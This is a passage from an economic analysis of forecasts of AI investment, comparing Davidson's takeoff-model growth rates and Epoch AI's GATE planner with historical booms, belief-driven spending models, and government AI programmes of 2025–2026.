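Davidson also supports his figure without relying on historical cases. If a developer plans to spend $1 trillion on computation for one training run, research that doubles FLOP/$ would save it $500 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much on the research. That is about seven times the semiconductor industry's annual research budget. He also expects that the field could recruit enough skilled people from finance, physics and materials science to double every three or four years. In the first argument, he estimates what the research is worth to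 the buyer, as a model with endogenous investment would.

### Software research

The historical evidence for software comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the researchers who published machine learning papers and weighted them by scientists' salaries in their countries. Adjusted for inflation, research inputs grew between 2012 and 2020 by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked data).

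Davidson thinks these rates are too high because many authors do not work on research full time and the salary weights ignore that most newcomers are young. He starts from the lowest figure, partly because he also used it to estimate the returns to software research, and adds five percentage points for higher demand after wake-up. The resulting 25% is lower than the growth Besiroglu measured in two of the three subfields, years before any wake-up.

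### Peak shares of national income

Davidson also sets ceilings on spending, since growth rates don't determine where it stops. He caps world spending on compute at 10% or 30% of world output, based on what the world pays in wages. For hardware research, he starts from the semiconductor industry's ratio of revenue to research spending, which he puts at six. If chip revenue rose to $30 trillion a year, that ratio would put research spending at $5 trillion. He halves this to $2.5 trillion, or about 3% of world output, because the world spends only about $2 trillion on all research. However, his figures of $550 billion in revenue and $70 billion in research give a ratio of almost eight, which would lower the starting figure to $3.8 trillion.

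Past investment booms offer a separate check on these ceilings. The figures below for American government programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Those for railways come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). The share for telecoms is calculated from data in McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

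| Case | Peak share of national output | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1942–46 | The project had built the atomic bomb and the war was over |
| Apollo programme | 0.4% in 1966 | 1960–73 | Astronauts had reached the Moon |
| US energy research | 0.1% in 1980 | highest from 1975 to 1980 | Oil prices fell during the 1980s |
| British railways | 7.3% in 1847 | above 4% from 1846 to 1849 | High costs, weak demand and heavy losses for investors |
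| US communications equipment | 1.2% in 2000 | boom from 1997 to 2000 | Too few customers, price cuts and a shortage of finance |

None of these cases reached 10% of national output, and the only one to come close stayed above 4% for four years, whereas Davidson's ceilings apply to the whole world and have no time limit. Only military spending has reached such high shares, and only when governments feared for their survival. Harrison reports that Germany spent a sixth of its national income on its armed forces in 1938, and that the Soviet Union spent perhaps a fifth in 1940, before Germany invaded. But AI that could do most human work would be far more valuable than a railway, so the historical cases cannot rule out a higher share.

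### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what the American government could buy if it made an effort on AI similar to the Manhattan Project. That project's peak share of the economy would be about $122 billion a year today. They also use NASA's share at the height of Apollo, which they put at 0.8%, or $244 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service's figures suggest a share nearer 0.6%, since Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966.

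In this calculation, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. Computation per dollar rises by 30% a year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A run that size would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

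Berg and Ho then found that $244 billion a year was also about what American companies would spend if Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend. By 2025, the budget of the largest peacetime government project was therefore no longer a useful upper limit for private spending on AI. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) cites an estimate that four companies will spend about $650 billion in 2026, around 2% of US GDP.

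A government project could concentrate the country's AI chips. Berg and Ho estimate that combining them would give the project four to five times as much computation as the largest existing project, which would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. In Davidson's terms, this would raise the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run without increasing total spending.

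*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that Apollo is a better model for a national AI programme than the Manhattan Project because it drew on the whole of society. Spending on both projects peaked at the same share of GDP, but Apollo lasted 14 years instead of five and cost more than four times as much after adjusting for inflation. Peak share alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a country will spend in total.

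### Railways and telecoms

In the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, private investors paid for almost everything. Odlyzko's figures show annual investment rising from £5.0 million in 1844 to £43.9 million in 1847, or 72% a year. By then, railways took half of all investment in Britain. Spending then fell by 70% in three years, to £13.1 million in 1850.

The boom in railway construction outlasted the boom in railway shares by about two years. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investors had paid only a small deposit on their shares and had to pay the rest when companies asked for it. Once companies had spent heavily on a line, their owners also preferred to finish it and earn a little rather than abandon it and earn nothing. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, reports that the companies still built only about half of the 8,000 miles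 that Parliament approved. Railways cost more to build and run, and carried fewer people and goods, than investors had expected.

A boom can end even when its investors do well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the smaller railway mania of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable. Annual investment rose tenfold between 1834 and 1839, reaching 2% of GDP, then fell by more than half over the next four years. It recovered only when a new boom began. Britain had a third railway mania in the 1860s, which ended in financial crashes in 1866 and 1867. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) notes that high interest rates had not stopped the mania.

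The American telecoms boom also depended on forecasts of demand. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces its start in 1997 to changes in technology and regulation that made the industry's future very hard to predict. An industry representative told the Richmond Fed that companies were quoting statistics in which internet traffic doubled every 90 days (roughly 17-fold growth in a year), when it was growing at about 100% a year. When the expected customers did not appear, companies cut prices, profits fell and investors stopped providing money.

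McCarthy worked out what telephone companies must have expected to earn. They had invested between 15% and 20% of the value of their existing equipment in most years, but almost 33% in 2000. To justify that, their profits would have had to grow by about 9–10% a year after inflation, compared with 3.5% before the boom. Noam (2006) reports that capital investment by network companies fell by half after the crash.

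### Choosing cases that grew

Davidson mostly chose cases in which spending rose quickly. This makes sense because he wants to know how fast spending can grow when people try to increase it, and he would learn little about that from cases in which nobody tried. But he also leaves out cases in which people tried and the expansion failed or ended early.

After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government saw a serious threat, and President Carter called the response the "moral equivalent of war". Funding for energy research rose quickly, but its peak share of GDP was only a quarter of Apollo's, and it fell throughout the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, while energy research had to reduce dependence on any single source, protect the environment and produce technology that companies could sell. Wake-up could lead to a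 similar result if governments and companies agreed that AI was important but disagreed about what to build.

His choice of periods has a similar effect. The figures for American defence, civilian and space research all end between 1962 and 1966. Federal research spending peaked at almost 2% of GDP in 1964 and fell to about 0.7% over the next fifty years, according to the passage that Nintil quotes. Periods that ran into the 1970s would probably have given lower growth rates. For railways, measuring from 1844 to 1850 instead of 1844 to 1847 reduces the growth of annual investment from 72% a year to 16%.

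### Government orders and private profit

Governments can keep paying for a project that would ruin a private investor. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million through 1944, and the final cost through 1946 was $2.2 billion. Congressional leaders approved the money knowing almost nothing about its purpose. No company building data centres could count on such patient backers, so wartime growth rates apply to AI only if governments guarantee orders or if profits are large enough to replace those guarantees.

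Private investment can take a larger share of national output than government projects do. British railway investors put up a share 18 times as large as the Manhattan Project's peak. The government-funded Manhattan Project and Apollo programme wound down after reaching their goals, while the private railway boom of the 1840s and the telecoms boom ended when investors realised they had overestimated demand. A single growth rate cannot represent that kind of collapse.

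### Converting factories and building new ones

Munitions output rose so quickly partly because car plants and other civilian factories could make weapons. The Soviet Union had planned for this before the war by placing defence orders throughout civilian industry. Other factories can't make cutting-edge chips, so Davidson expects chip production to grow more slowly than munitions did.

That is true of chips in general, but a factory that makes advanced chips for phones can often switch to AI chips. When Davidson wrote, AI chips brought in about $20 billion a year, less than 4% of the semiconductor industry's revenue. Production of AI chips could therefore grow quickly for years without a large increase in total chip production. He cites projections in which the AI chip market grows 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion, more than half of the whole industry's revenue when he wrote. If wake-up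 came before that, converting factories would allow growth closer to wartime rates, but if it came later, most of the growth would have to come from new factories.

### Prices and quantities

Davidson's 22% is a growth rate for the number of chips, but some of his evidence measures revenue. Revenue also rises when chips get better or more expensive, so its growth can overstate growth in the number of chips. If a quarter of TSMC's 29% growth came from higher prices, its output would have grown at only about 22%. Strong demand after wake-up would make this problem worse. Berg and Ho don't account for rising prices either, though they acknowledge that a national project could push up the price of computation.

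The same problem affects research budgets. The government and company figures measure spending in dollars, adjusted only for general inflation. The 2–10% estimates for other fields come from a study that divides spending by the salary of a skilled worker, which is closer to counting researchers. If budgets grow at 17% a year and researchers' salaries rise 5% a year faster than other prices, the number of researchers grows at only 12%. A rush to hire chip designers would probably raise salaries, so part of the extra money would pay for higher salaries instead of more research.

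Spending can grow much faster than useful capacity, as it did with Britain's railways. Investment grew at 72% a year while wholesale prices rose by only about 6% a year, so inflation explains little of the increase. The length of railway in service grew at 19% a year between 1844 and 1850, and at 28% in its two fastest years. It grew more slowly than investment because lines took years to build and Britain already had more than 2,000 miles of them. Computing capacity also builds up over time, although old chips go out of use much sooner than old railways.

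### Which cases fit chips best

TSMC's growth and the time needed to build chip factories are the closest matches for chip production, because they involve the same product and physical obstacles. TSMC's ten-year growth rate of 14% is a better guide to a long expansion than its two-year rate of 29%. In the three-year example, factory building times allow growth of 14% to 23%, depending on how many new factories the existing ones can support. The railway network is a less similar case, but it shows what private investors achieved with large, slow construction projects, and its 19% growth falls in the same range.

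Together these cases suggest that the number of chips could grow by roughly 15–25% a year for several years. Davidson's 22% is in the upper half of that range. The munitions case is mainly evidence that growth could be much faster in a short burst, especially if factories can switch from other chips to AI chips.

His 17% growth rate for hardware research has weaker support. ASML, Nvidia and TSMC are the closest cases, and only two of the three expanded research that quickly. Post-war government programmes show that a rich country can sustain such growth for more than a decade, but they started from smaller budgets and did not have to make a profit.

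The cases are least informative about how long spending will keep growing. Davidson's rates depend on demand staying ahead of supply until spending reaches its ceiling. Railway and telecoms investors expected the same of their own industries, and spending in both industries fell by half or more within a few years of its peak.

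## How attention from investors, the public and governments changes spending

Investment in railways and telecoms rose and fell with what investors believed about future demand. Davidson's wake-up is also a change in beliefs, but the Full Takeoff Model just assumes that spending grows faster once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks. To derive that growth, a forecaster has to know who changes their mind, what convinces them and how much more they then want to spend.

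### Who has to be convinced, and by what

In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson discusses wake-up among the governments of powerful countries, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. When he wrote, governments, investors and chipmakers already considered AI strategically important, but he thought they acted as if it were worth far less than it is. By that standard, wake-up requires a change in budgets, not just warnings. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave an official warning in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that Americans had not yet grasped how deeply AI would affect their economy and security, and called for big decisions at once.

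In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) thinks that wake-up will come, at the latest, when AI is producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expects it much earlier, because impressive demonstrations will show that AI could take over a large part of office work. He suggests reading his eight-year estimate for a takeoff without automation as roughly what would happen if developers only ever used their AI for demos.

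A technology executive can judge a demonstration, but demonstrations may not convince everyone. A bank wants to see revenue that will repay its loan, and a government may care most about a rival's progress. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes competition between the United States and China as increasingly a test of their systems of government and economies, as well as their technology. A government that sees AI this way has a reason to spend even if the spending never makes a profit. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) finds a related motive elsewhere, in countries that are trying to build up their own industries because they fear depending on others for AI.

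An AI accident could raise or lower spending. Officials might conclude that AI is powerful enough to deserve a larger budget, or voters might conclude that companies should slow down.

### How belief becomes money

A company that wants to spend more on AI can sell shares, borrow or reinvest its revenue. Shareholders gain more if AI turns out to be worth more, so a small chance of a very large profit can attract them. Lenders are owed the same amount however large the profit is, so they care mainly about the chance of repayment. A company can reinvest revenue without persuading investors or lenders, but it can't reinvest more than its customers pay.

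Governments can build data centres from their own budgets, buy AI services for ministries and armed forces, or subsidise private projects. When a government buys services, the supplier gains revenue that it can reinvest or borrow against. A subsidy makes investment cheaper for companies that already want to invest. Governments also control building permits, electricity connections and export licences, which can matter as much as money when companies have enough money but nowhere to build.

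### A model in which spending jumps

A simple model shows how incentives can produce a sudden rise in desired spending. Suppose an actor chooses its spending I to maximise

a × p × V × ln(I) − I

where p is the probability it assigns to AI paying off, V is the value of the prize, and a measures how strongly success depends on spending. The logarithm means that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to the expected gain. Another dollar adds apV/I to that gain and costs one dollar, so the best level of spending is

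I = a × p × V

Suppose the prize is $10 trillion and a is 0.1, so that each doubling of spending secures another 7% of the prize if AI pays off. An actor that puts the probability at 2% wants to spend $20 billion. If a demonstration raises the probability to 10%, it wants to spend $100 billion. Desired spending rises fivefold as soon as the belief does, even though the formula has no separate term for a wake-up.

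Such a change doesn't require extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observation raises the estimated probability that AI will pay off from 2% to 10% if it is about 5.4 times as likely in a world where AI pays off as in one where it doesn't. But only sceptics can increase their estimate fivefold. Someone who already puts the probability at 50% can at most double it, so if their spending more than doubles, they must also expect a bigger prize or believe that spending matters more.

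For the same reason, people's beliefs cannot be inferred from a jump in spending. A $20 billion budget is equally consistent with a 2% chance of winning $10 trillion and a 20% chance of winning $1 trillion.

The fivefold response also depends on the logarithm. Other assumptions about diminishing returns give very different results when belief rises fivefold:

| How the gain depends on spending | Increase in desired spending | Years to meet it if supply grows at 22% |
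|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square root of spending | 25-fold | 15 |
| Grows with the logarithm of spending | 5-fold | 7 |
| Approaches a ceiling, with the shortfall proportional to 1/I | 2.2-fold | 4 |

A forecaster using this approach therefore needs evidence about how much another dollar improves an actor's chances. Without it, the size of the jump is as much a guess as Davidson's growth rates.

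### Demand can jump while supply climbs

Davidson points out that nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips when he wrote, because the factories did not make that many. Anyone trying to spend that much would have had to buy other, much less suitable chips. Hiring $100 billion worth of AI researchers would have been similarly difficult, since it takes time to attract and train good people.

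If the supply of chips grows at 22% a year, it takes 7.3 years to grow fivefold. A single developer can move faster by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. If that share grows at 72% a year, Davidson's lower rate, the developer's largest training run would use five times as many chips after 2.2 years, even if the world's total stayed the same. Only a few buyers can do this, because one developer's larger share leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

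In the model, buyers want to spend apV dollars, whatever a chip costs. If belief rises fivefold, spending immediately does too. The number of chips doesn't change at first, so their price also rises fivefold, then falls back as factories catch up. If chipmakers raise prices less than fivefold, customers have to wait for deliveries.

Davidson's forecast leaves out such price rises, so dollar spending could jump suddenly after wake-up even if the smooth acceleration he predicts is correct. Testing the forecast against company accounts therefore requires separating changes in price from changes in quantity.

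He also accepts that higher demand can raise the supply of workers a little by drawing people from other well-paid work. The effect shrinks as demand grows, because few people have the expertise to train newcomers.

### One sudden wake-up or several partial ones

The Full Takeoff Model uses a single wake-up date for the whole world. The table compares a single wake-up with a staggered one, in which five equally large groups of buyers each raise their desired spending fivefold, one group every two years. Demand and supply both start at 1, and supply grows at 22% a year until it meets demand.

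| Years since the first wake-up | Demand, one wake-up | Supply, one wake-up | Demand, five wake-ups | Supply, five wake-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Supply reaches five times its starting level after 7.3 years with a single wake-up and after 8.8 years with five partial ones spread over eight years. The delay is only a year and a half because factories are busy almost the whole time in both cases. But after a single wake-up, buyers at first want five times as many chips as they can get, while with five partial ones they never want more than 1.8 times as many. Assuming a single date is therefore tolerable for forecasting the number of chips, but poor for forecasting prices and profits.

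The groups are unlikely to be independent. Other companies can treat one company's large order as evidence, and one country's programme gives its rivals a reason to start their own. These reactions would bring the five dates closer together and make the result more like a single wake-up.

Supply grows at 22% only if chipmakers believe that demand will last long enough to pay for new factories. If they become convinced two years later than their customers, and do not expand in the meantime, the fivefold increase takes more than nine years. Davidson's growth rate for chips therefore depends on what chipmakers believe as well as on how fast they can build.

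### Government programmes in 2025 and 2026

Government announcements are a poor measure of government spending. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives the total as about €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed. *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (ABC News, 2026) reports the public share as the amount the EU plans to invest. A forecaster could therefore record the same programme as €30 billion, €10 billion or €1 billion.

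If the full €30 billion is spent, the sites would together more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, with at least 100,000 advanced chips at each. At the $30,000 per chip that *GATE* assumes for an H100, 700,000 chips would cost $21 billion, or about 60% of the budget. But €30 billion is about 5% of what four American companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone. The chips would also come from American suppliers, so European buyers would compete for the same limited supply.

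The EU hopes that public money will attract additional private money. In the belief model, whether €10 billion would attract any depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the state pays a third of the cost, total investment rises by half with logarithmic returns, but companies' own contribution stays the same. With a square-root curve, where returns diminish more slowly, total investment rises by 125% and companies' own contribution by 50%.

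In the United Arab Emirates, the gap between plans and results is easiest to measure in electrical power. The country announced a 5-gigawatt campus with American partner companies in 2025. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported in December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the developer was starting to bring them into operation. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4% of the full plan. At the same cost per gigawatt, that much working capacity would cost about $6 billion.

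The rest of the plan has become less certain. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and officials then began to consider spreading the project across the country, building parts of it underground and adding air defences. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was proceeding as planned. Electricity is another constraint. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the complete campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

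The American government supported the Emirati project mainly by giving it access to technology. In return for Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres belonging to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. An export licence can thus redirect billions of dollars of investment even though it doesn't appear in any public budget.

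Public money can arrive slowly, as it did with American subsidies for chip factories. When the government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel, it had paid the company only $2.2 billion of the $7.9 billion in grants awarded under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The government used the unpaid $5.7 billion to fund part of its stake. China set up a national AI investment fund in January 2025 with registered capital of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Registered capital is what a fund's owners have promised to pay in, so the figure does not show how much the fund has invested.

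Military budgets are larger but harder to interpret. According to Chatham House, EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. Spending grew by about 7% a year, and a rising share goes to new technologies, including AI. If 1% of the total went to AI, that would be almost four times the amount firmly committed to the gigafactories.

Governments outside the United States and China also start from a small base. In a paper cited by Computer Weekly, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain find that those two countries receive about 65% of the world's investment in AI. They advise other countries to combine selected local investments with partnerships instead of trying to build everything themselves. Countries that followed this advice would add less to world demand for chips than their fear of dependence might suggest.

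### When attention reduces spending

Attention to AI can reduce investment if people decide they want less of it. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), on the website Political Wire, reports that they sided against the data centres in almost every vote. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so even people who expect AI to succeed may oppose data centres near them.

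Companies facing a local ban usually try to move a project before cancelling it. If the available sites make computation 25% more expensive, companies in the logarithmic model spend the same number of dollars and get 20% less computation. Delay, however, reduces desired spending. If investors require a return of 10% a year, receiving the prize a year later lowers its present value, and therefore desired spending, by 9%. Spending data would therefore reflect the delay but might not reflect the higher cost.

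In the model, regulation affects spending by changing the prize or the chance of winning it. A rule that removed a third of AI's commercial value would cut desired spending by a third. An expected rule has the same effect as an existing one, so spending can fall before a legislature passes it.

Short safety pauses have little direct effect on investment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, as *GATE* assumes, leaving them idle for that long wastes less than 1% of their value. A pause would matter more if it led investors to expect longer ones, or if it delayed products that bring in revenue.

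A loss of confidence could have a much larger effect. CFG, a European think tank, describes a scenario in which AI fails to transform the economy as quickly as promised and private investors stop funding huge training facilities. Demand for computation can fall as suddenly as it can rise, but companies would still have the chips they had already bought. If they decided they needed only half of their computing capacity, they could stop buying chips for more than two years while the old ones wore out, and chipmakers would lose nearly all their AI sales during that time.

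### Whether developers should scale up early

Attention also complicates the choice between making training runs larger now and waiting. Davidson thinks scaling early leaves less room for a sudden jump later, but it might draw the attention that raises spending and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

In Davidson's toy model, a takeoff across his best-guess gap lasts about two years longer if developers use up one of two remaining orders of magnitude of room in advance. The drawback is that wake-up comes sooner, and Davidson does not estimate by how many years.

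Davidson argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is especially useful when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones that will follow. He also expects a slower takeoff to leave more time to react to clear evidence of danger. Two extra years during takeoff could therefore be more useful than two years before it, though perhaps not more useful than ten.

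The objection that scaling early attracts attention and so increases spending becomes weaker once the main investors and governments are already spending heavily, because another large training run then attracts less new attention. The objection still applies to actors that have announced programmes without funding them, such as the EU, since an impressive new model could lead them to commit the money.

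The room for a jump can also come back. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs while the number of chips kept growing at 22% a year, they would regain room for a tenfold jump in about ten years. A pause of eleven days restores less than 1%. A government could create room much faster by combining the chips of several companies, as in the national project that Berg and Ho imagine. Early scaling by separate companies does not prevent that kind of jump, and could help cause one if it alarms a government.

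## Spending chosen by an optimising planner

In *GATE*, a social planner chooses how much to invest. This imagined decision-maker controls the whole world's output and allocates it to maximise people's welfare over time. Spending doesn't follow a path fixed in advance or switch to a faster rate at a wake-up date. The developers chose a planner to avoid guessing how many companies will compete in AI or what they will charge. In the standard version, the planner knows exactly how much computation it will take to automate every task.

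### The planner's goal

The planner maximises the sum, over all future years, of

e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person in year t, β is the discount rate, n is population growth, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. The first factor gives later years less weight, partly offset by the larger number of people alive to benefit. The second turns consumption into welfare. By default, β is 5% a year, n is 0.25% and η is 1.45. If consumption per person doubles, an extra dollar then adds only about 37% as much welfare as before.

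These parameters determine how much an investment has to earn. In models of this kind, the planner gives up a dollar of consumption only if the return is at least

required return = β + η × growth rate of consumption per person

The required return is about 8% when growth is 2% a year, and 34% when growth is 20%. A planner who expects AI to make everyone rich soon has a strong reason to consume more today, and will invest heavily only if returns are very high.

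### Ordinary capital, chips and research

Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. Ordinary capital means machines, buildings and everything else that isn't computing hardware. The developers start with world output of $110 trillion and ordinary capital worth $450 trillion. They set initial yearly spending at $200 billion on chips and data centres, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research.

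Ordinary capital (K) and computing capacity (Q) both grow with new purchases and shrink as old equipment wears out:

dK/dt = k − 0.065K

dQ/dt = qH − 0.3Q

Here k and q are the dollar values of new capital and new chips at normal prices, and H is the number of operations a year that one dollar's worth of new chips can perform.

The planner pays more than the normal price when it expands quickly. For ordinary capital, the total cost is k + k²/(2K), so adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 5% extra, and adding 100% costs 50% extra. (A table in the paper describes this cost as much higher. It says that investing a sum equal to the whole stock would waste about 70% of the money, but the formula implies 27%.)

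For chips, the cost rises much more steeply:

cost = Q/(8H) × ((1 + 2qH/Q)^4 − 1)

Q/H is what the existing chips would cost at normal prices, and qH/Q is the number of new chips relative to the existing stock. The 2 is roughly the number of years it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 represents how hard the chip supply chain is to expand, and is the developers' guess from a range of 3 to 5.

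| New chips as a share of the existing stock | Average price, as a multiple of normal | Price of the last chip, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |

Buying chips equal to 30% of the existing stock only replaces those that wear out in a year. For very large purchases, twice as many chips cost about 16 times as much. But the extra cost is lower when the existing stock is larger, so buying chips this year makes next year's expansion cheaper. This gives the planner a reason to start early.

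Research raises hardware and software efficiency according to a version of the semi-endogenous growth rule. For software efficiency S and research spending R,

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ × remaining room

where θ is a constant and the last term falls from 1 to 0 as technology approaches its limit. Hardware follows the same rule with different constants. For both, λ is 0.14, so ten times the research budget makes progress only 38% faster, and a hundred times the budget makes it 91% faster.

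Ignoring the limits on efficiency, technology grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending in the long run. That ratio is about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, both roughly a third of Davidson's returns to research. GATE uses the same underlying estimates but assumes that research effort grows only about a third as fast as spending, for example because salaries rise. The limits are 100,000 times today's efficiency for hardware and, by default, 10,000 times for software. Software progress therefore runs at half speed once algorithms are 100 times better than today's.

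### From computation to automated tasks

The planner spends part of each year's effective compute on training, and all of it accumulates in the largest training run. Chips wear out, but the training they have done does not. The size of the run, C, determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do:

share of tasks automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

AI starts to automate new tasks at C₀, about 10^30.5 FLOP, and reaches full automation at C₁, 10^36.5 FLOP. In between, each order of magnitude of effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. The developers took C₁ from Cotra's work on biological comparisons and let users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41. The share of tasks automated at the start, 10%, is also a rough estimate, based partly on how much the world already spends on computing.

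The planner also needs chips to run the AI. GATE counts "digital workers" by dividing the computation available for a task by the amount needed to replace one human worker. That amount ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. A dollar of chips today performs 10^18 operations a year, so the chips for one digital worker on the hardest task would cost $1 million, even at normal prices.

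Output depends on labour and ordinary capital, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.35. Labour combines human and digital work on all tasks, and tasks complement each other, so a shortage of labour on one task limits the value of extra labour on others. The table shows how much output would rise, compared with an economy without automation, if AI supplied unlimited labour for every automated task while ordinary capital stayed the same. This indicates how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy.

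| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 45-fold |

By default, displaced workers move to other tasks without delay or retraining. Even then, most of the gain comes late, when few human tasks remain.

### One year in the model

The simulation moves forward a year at a time, but the planner makes all its decisions at once. The program starts with a guess at how to divide output and computation in each of 160 years, then keeps making small changes that increase total welfare until it finds no more worth making. It reports roughly the first 80 years. In a plan that can't be improved, the last dollar spent on each use in a given year adds the same amount to total welfare, so the planner's choices in a single year can be described as comparisons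 between uses.

In the first year, an extra dollar of ordinary capital adds about 8.6 cents to yearly output. After depreciation, the return is about 2%, well below the required 8%. Machines will become more valuable once digital workers can use them, but the planner can put off most of that investment.

The planner buys chips because the training they do this year brings every later stage of automation closer, although they seem an even worse investment at first. They lose 30% of their value each year, and the largest training run would have to grow about 200-fold before the automated share started to rise, even with the most computation per task that GATE allows. More research also brings automation closer, but the low value of λ quickly limits what extra research money can achieve.

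The planner therefore spends less on consumption and ordinary capital and much more on chips. By the end of the year, the world has more computing capacity, better chips and algorithms, and a larger training run. Some of its other machines and buildings have worn out without being replaced. The next year starts from these stocks and the new level of output. *GATE*'s launch announcement also describes investment shifting from ordinary capital to computing long before AI produces much of value.

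### Why the optimum is so high

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use wages to explain the size of the planner's investment. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI able to do all their work could earn much of that. If extra spending now brings full automation forward by one year, the benefit in that year could be around $50 trillion.

Its value today depends on how far away full automation is and how rich people will be by then. The table applies GATE's 5% discount rate, then also allows for a dollar being worth less to people who consume twice as much.

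| Years until full automation | Value of one year's acceleration | Value if consumption per person has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $39 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 10 | $30 trillion | $11 trillion |
| 20 | $18 trillion | $7 trillion |

Even the lowest figure is more than 30 times the $200 billion a year that the developers use as their starting point.

Labour income is only a rough guide to what the planner gains, because it measures what the owners of AI could earn, whereas the planner's objective depends on total consumption. If AI only took over the work that people already do, total output would stay the same, so the gain comes from adding digital workers to the labour force. In GATE, doubling the labour available for every task raises output by 57%, or about $63 trillion a year at today's level of output, and after full automation the planner can keep doubling that labour.

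In GATE, the price of chips rises steeply as more are bought, which also makes the optimal investment high in dollars. The model starts with computing capacity of about 10^28 operations a year, which would cost only $10 billion at normal prices. Under its cost formula, spending $200 billion in a year adds 1.3 times the existing stock, and spending $25 trillion adds 5.4 times. Spending 125 times as much therefore buys about four times as many chips, and leaves the world with about three times as much computing capacity a year later.

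That is half an order of magnitude, which would save about six months if the largest training runs grew by one order of magnitude a year, as they did in the decade before Davidson's report. Six months of the world's labour income is $25 trillion before discounting, so the cost and the benefit are at least of similar size.

### The planner's spending

When Epoch AI published GATE in March 2025, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Potlogea and Ho later gave the optimum for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The world saves about 27% of its output, according to figures the developers used to estimate the capital stock, so the planner would spend almost all the world's savings on AI.

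Such spending leads to very fast growth. With the default settings, Potlogea and Ho find that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and the model predicts 23% for 2027. They call that prediction extremely unlikely to come true. Rejecting it makes it hard to keep much confidence in the $25 trillion figure, because both come from the same simulation and a planner who expected slower growth from automation would have less reason to spend so much.

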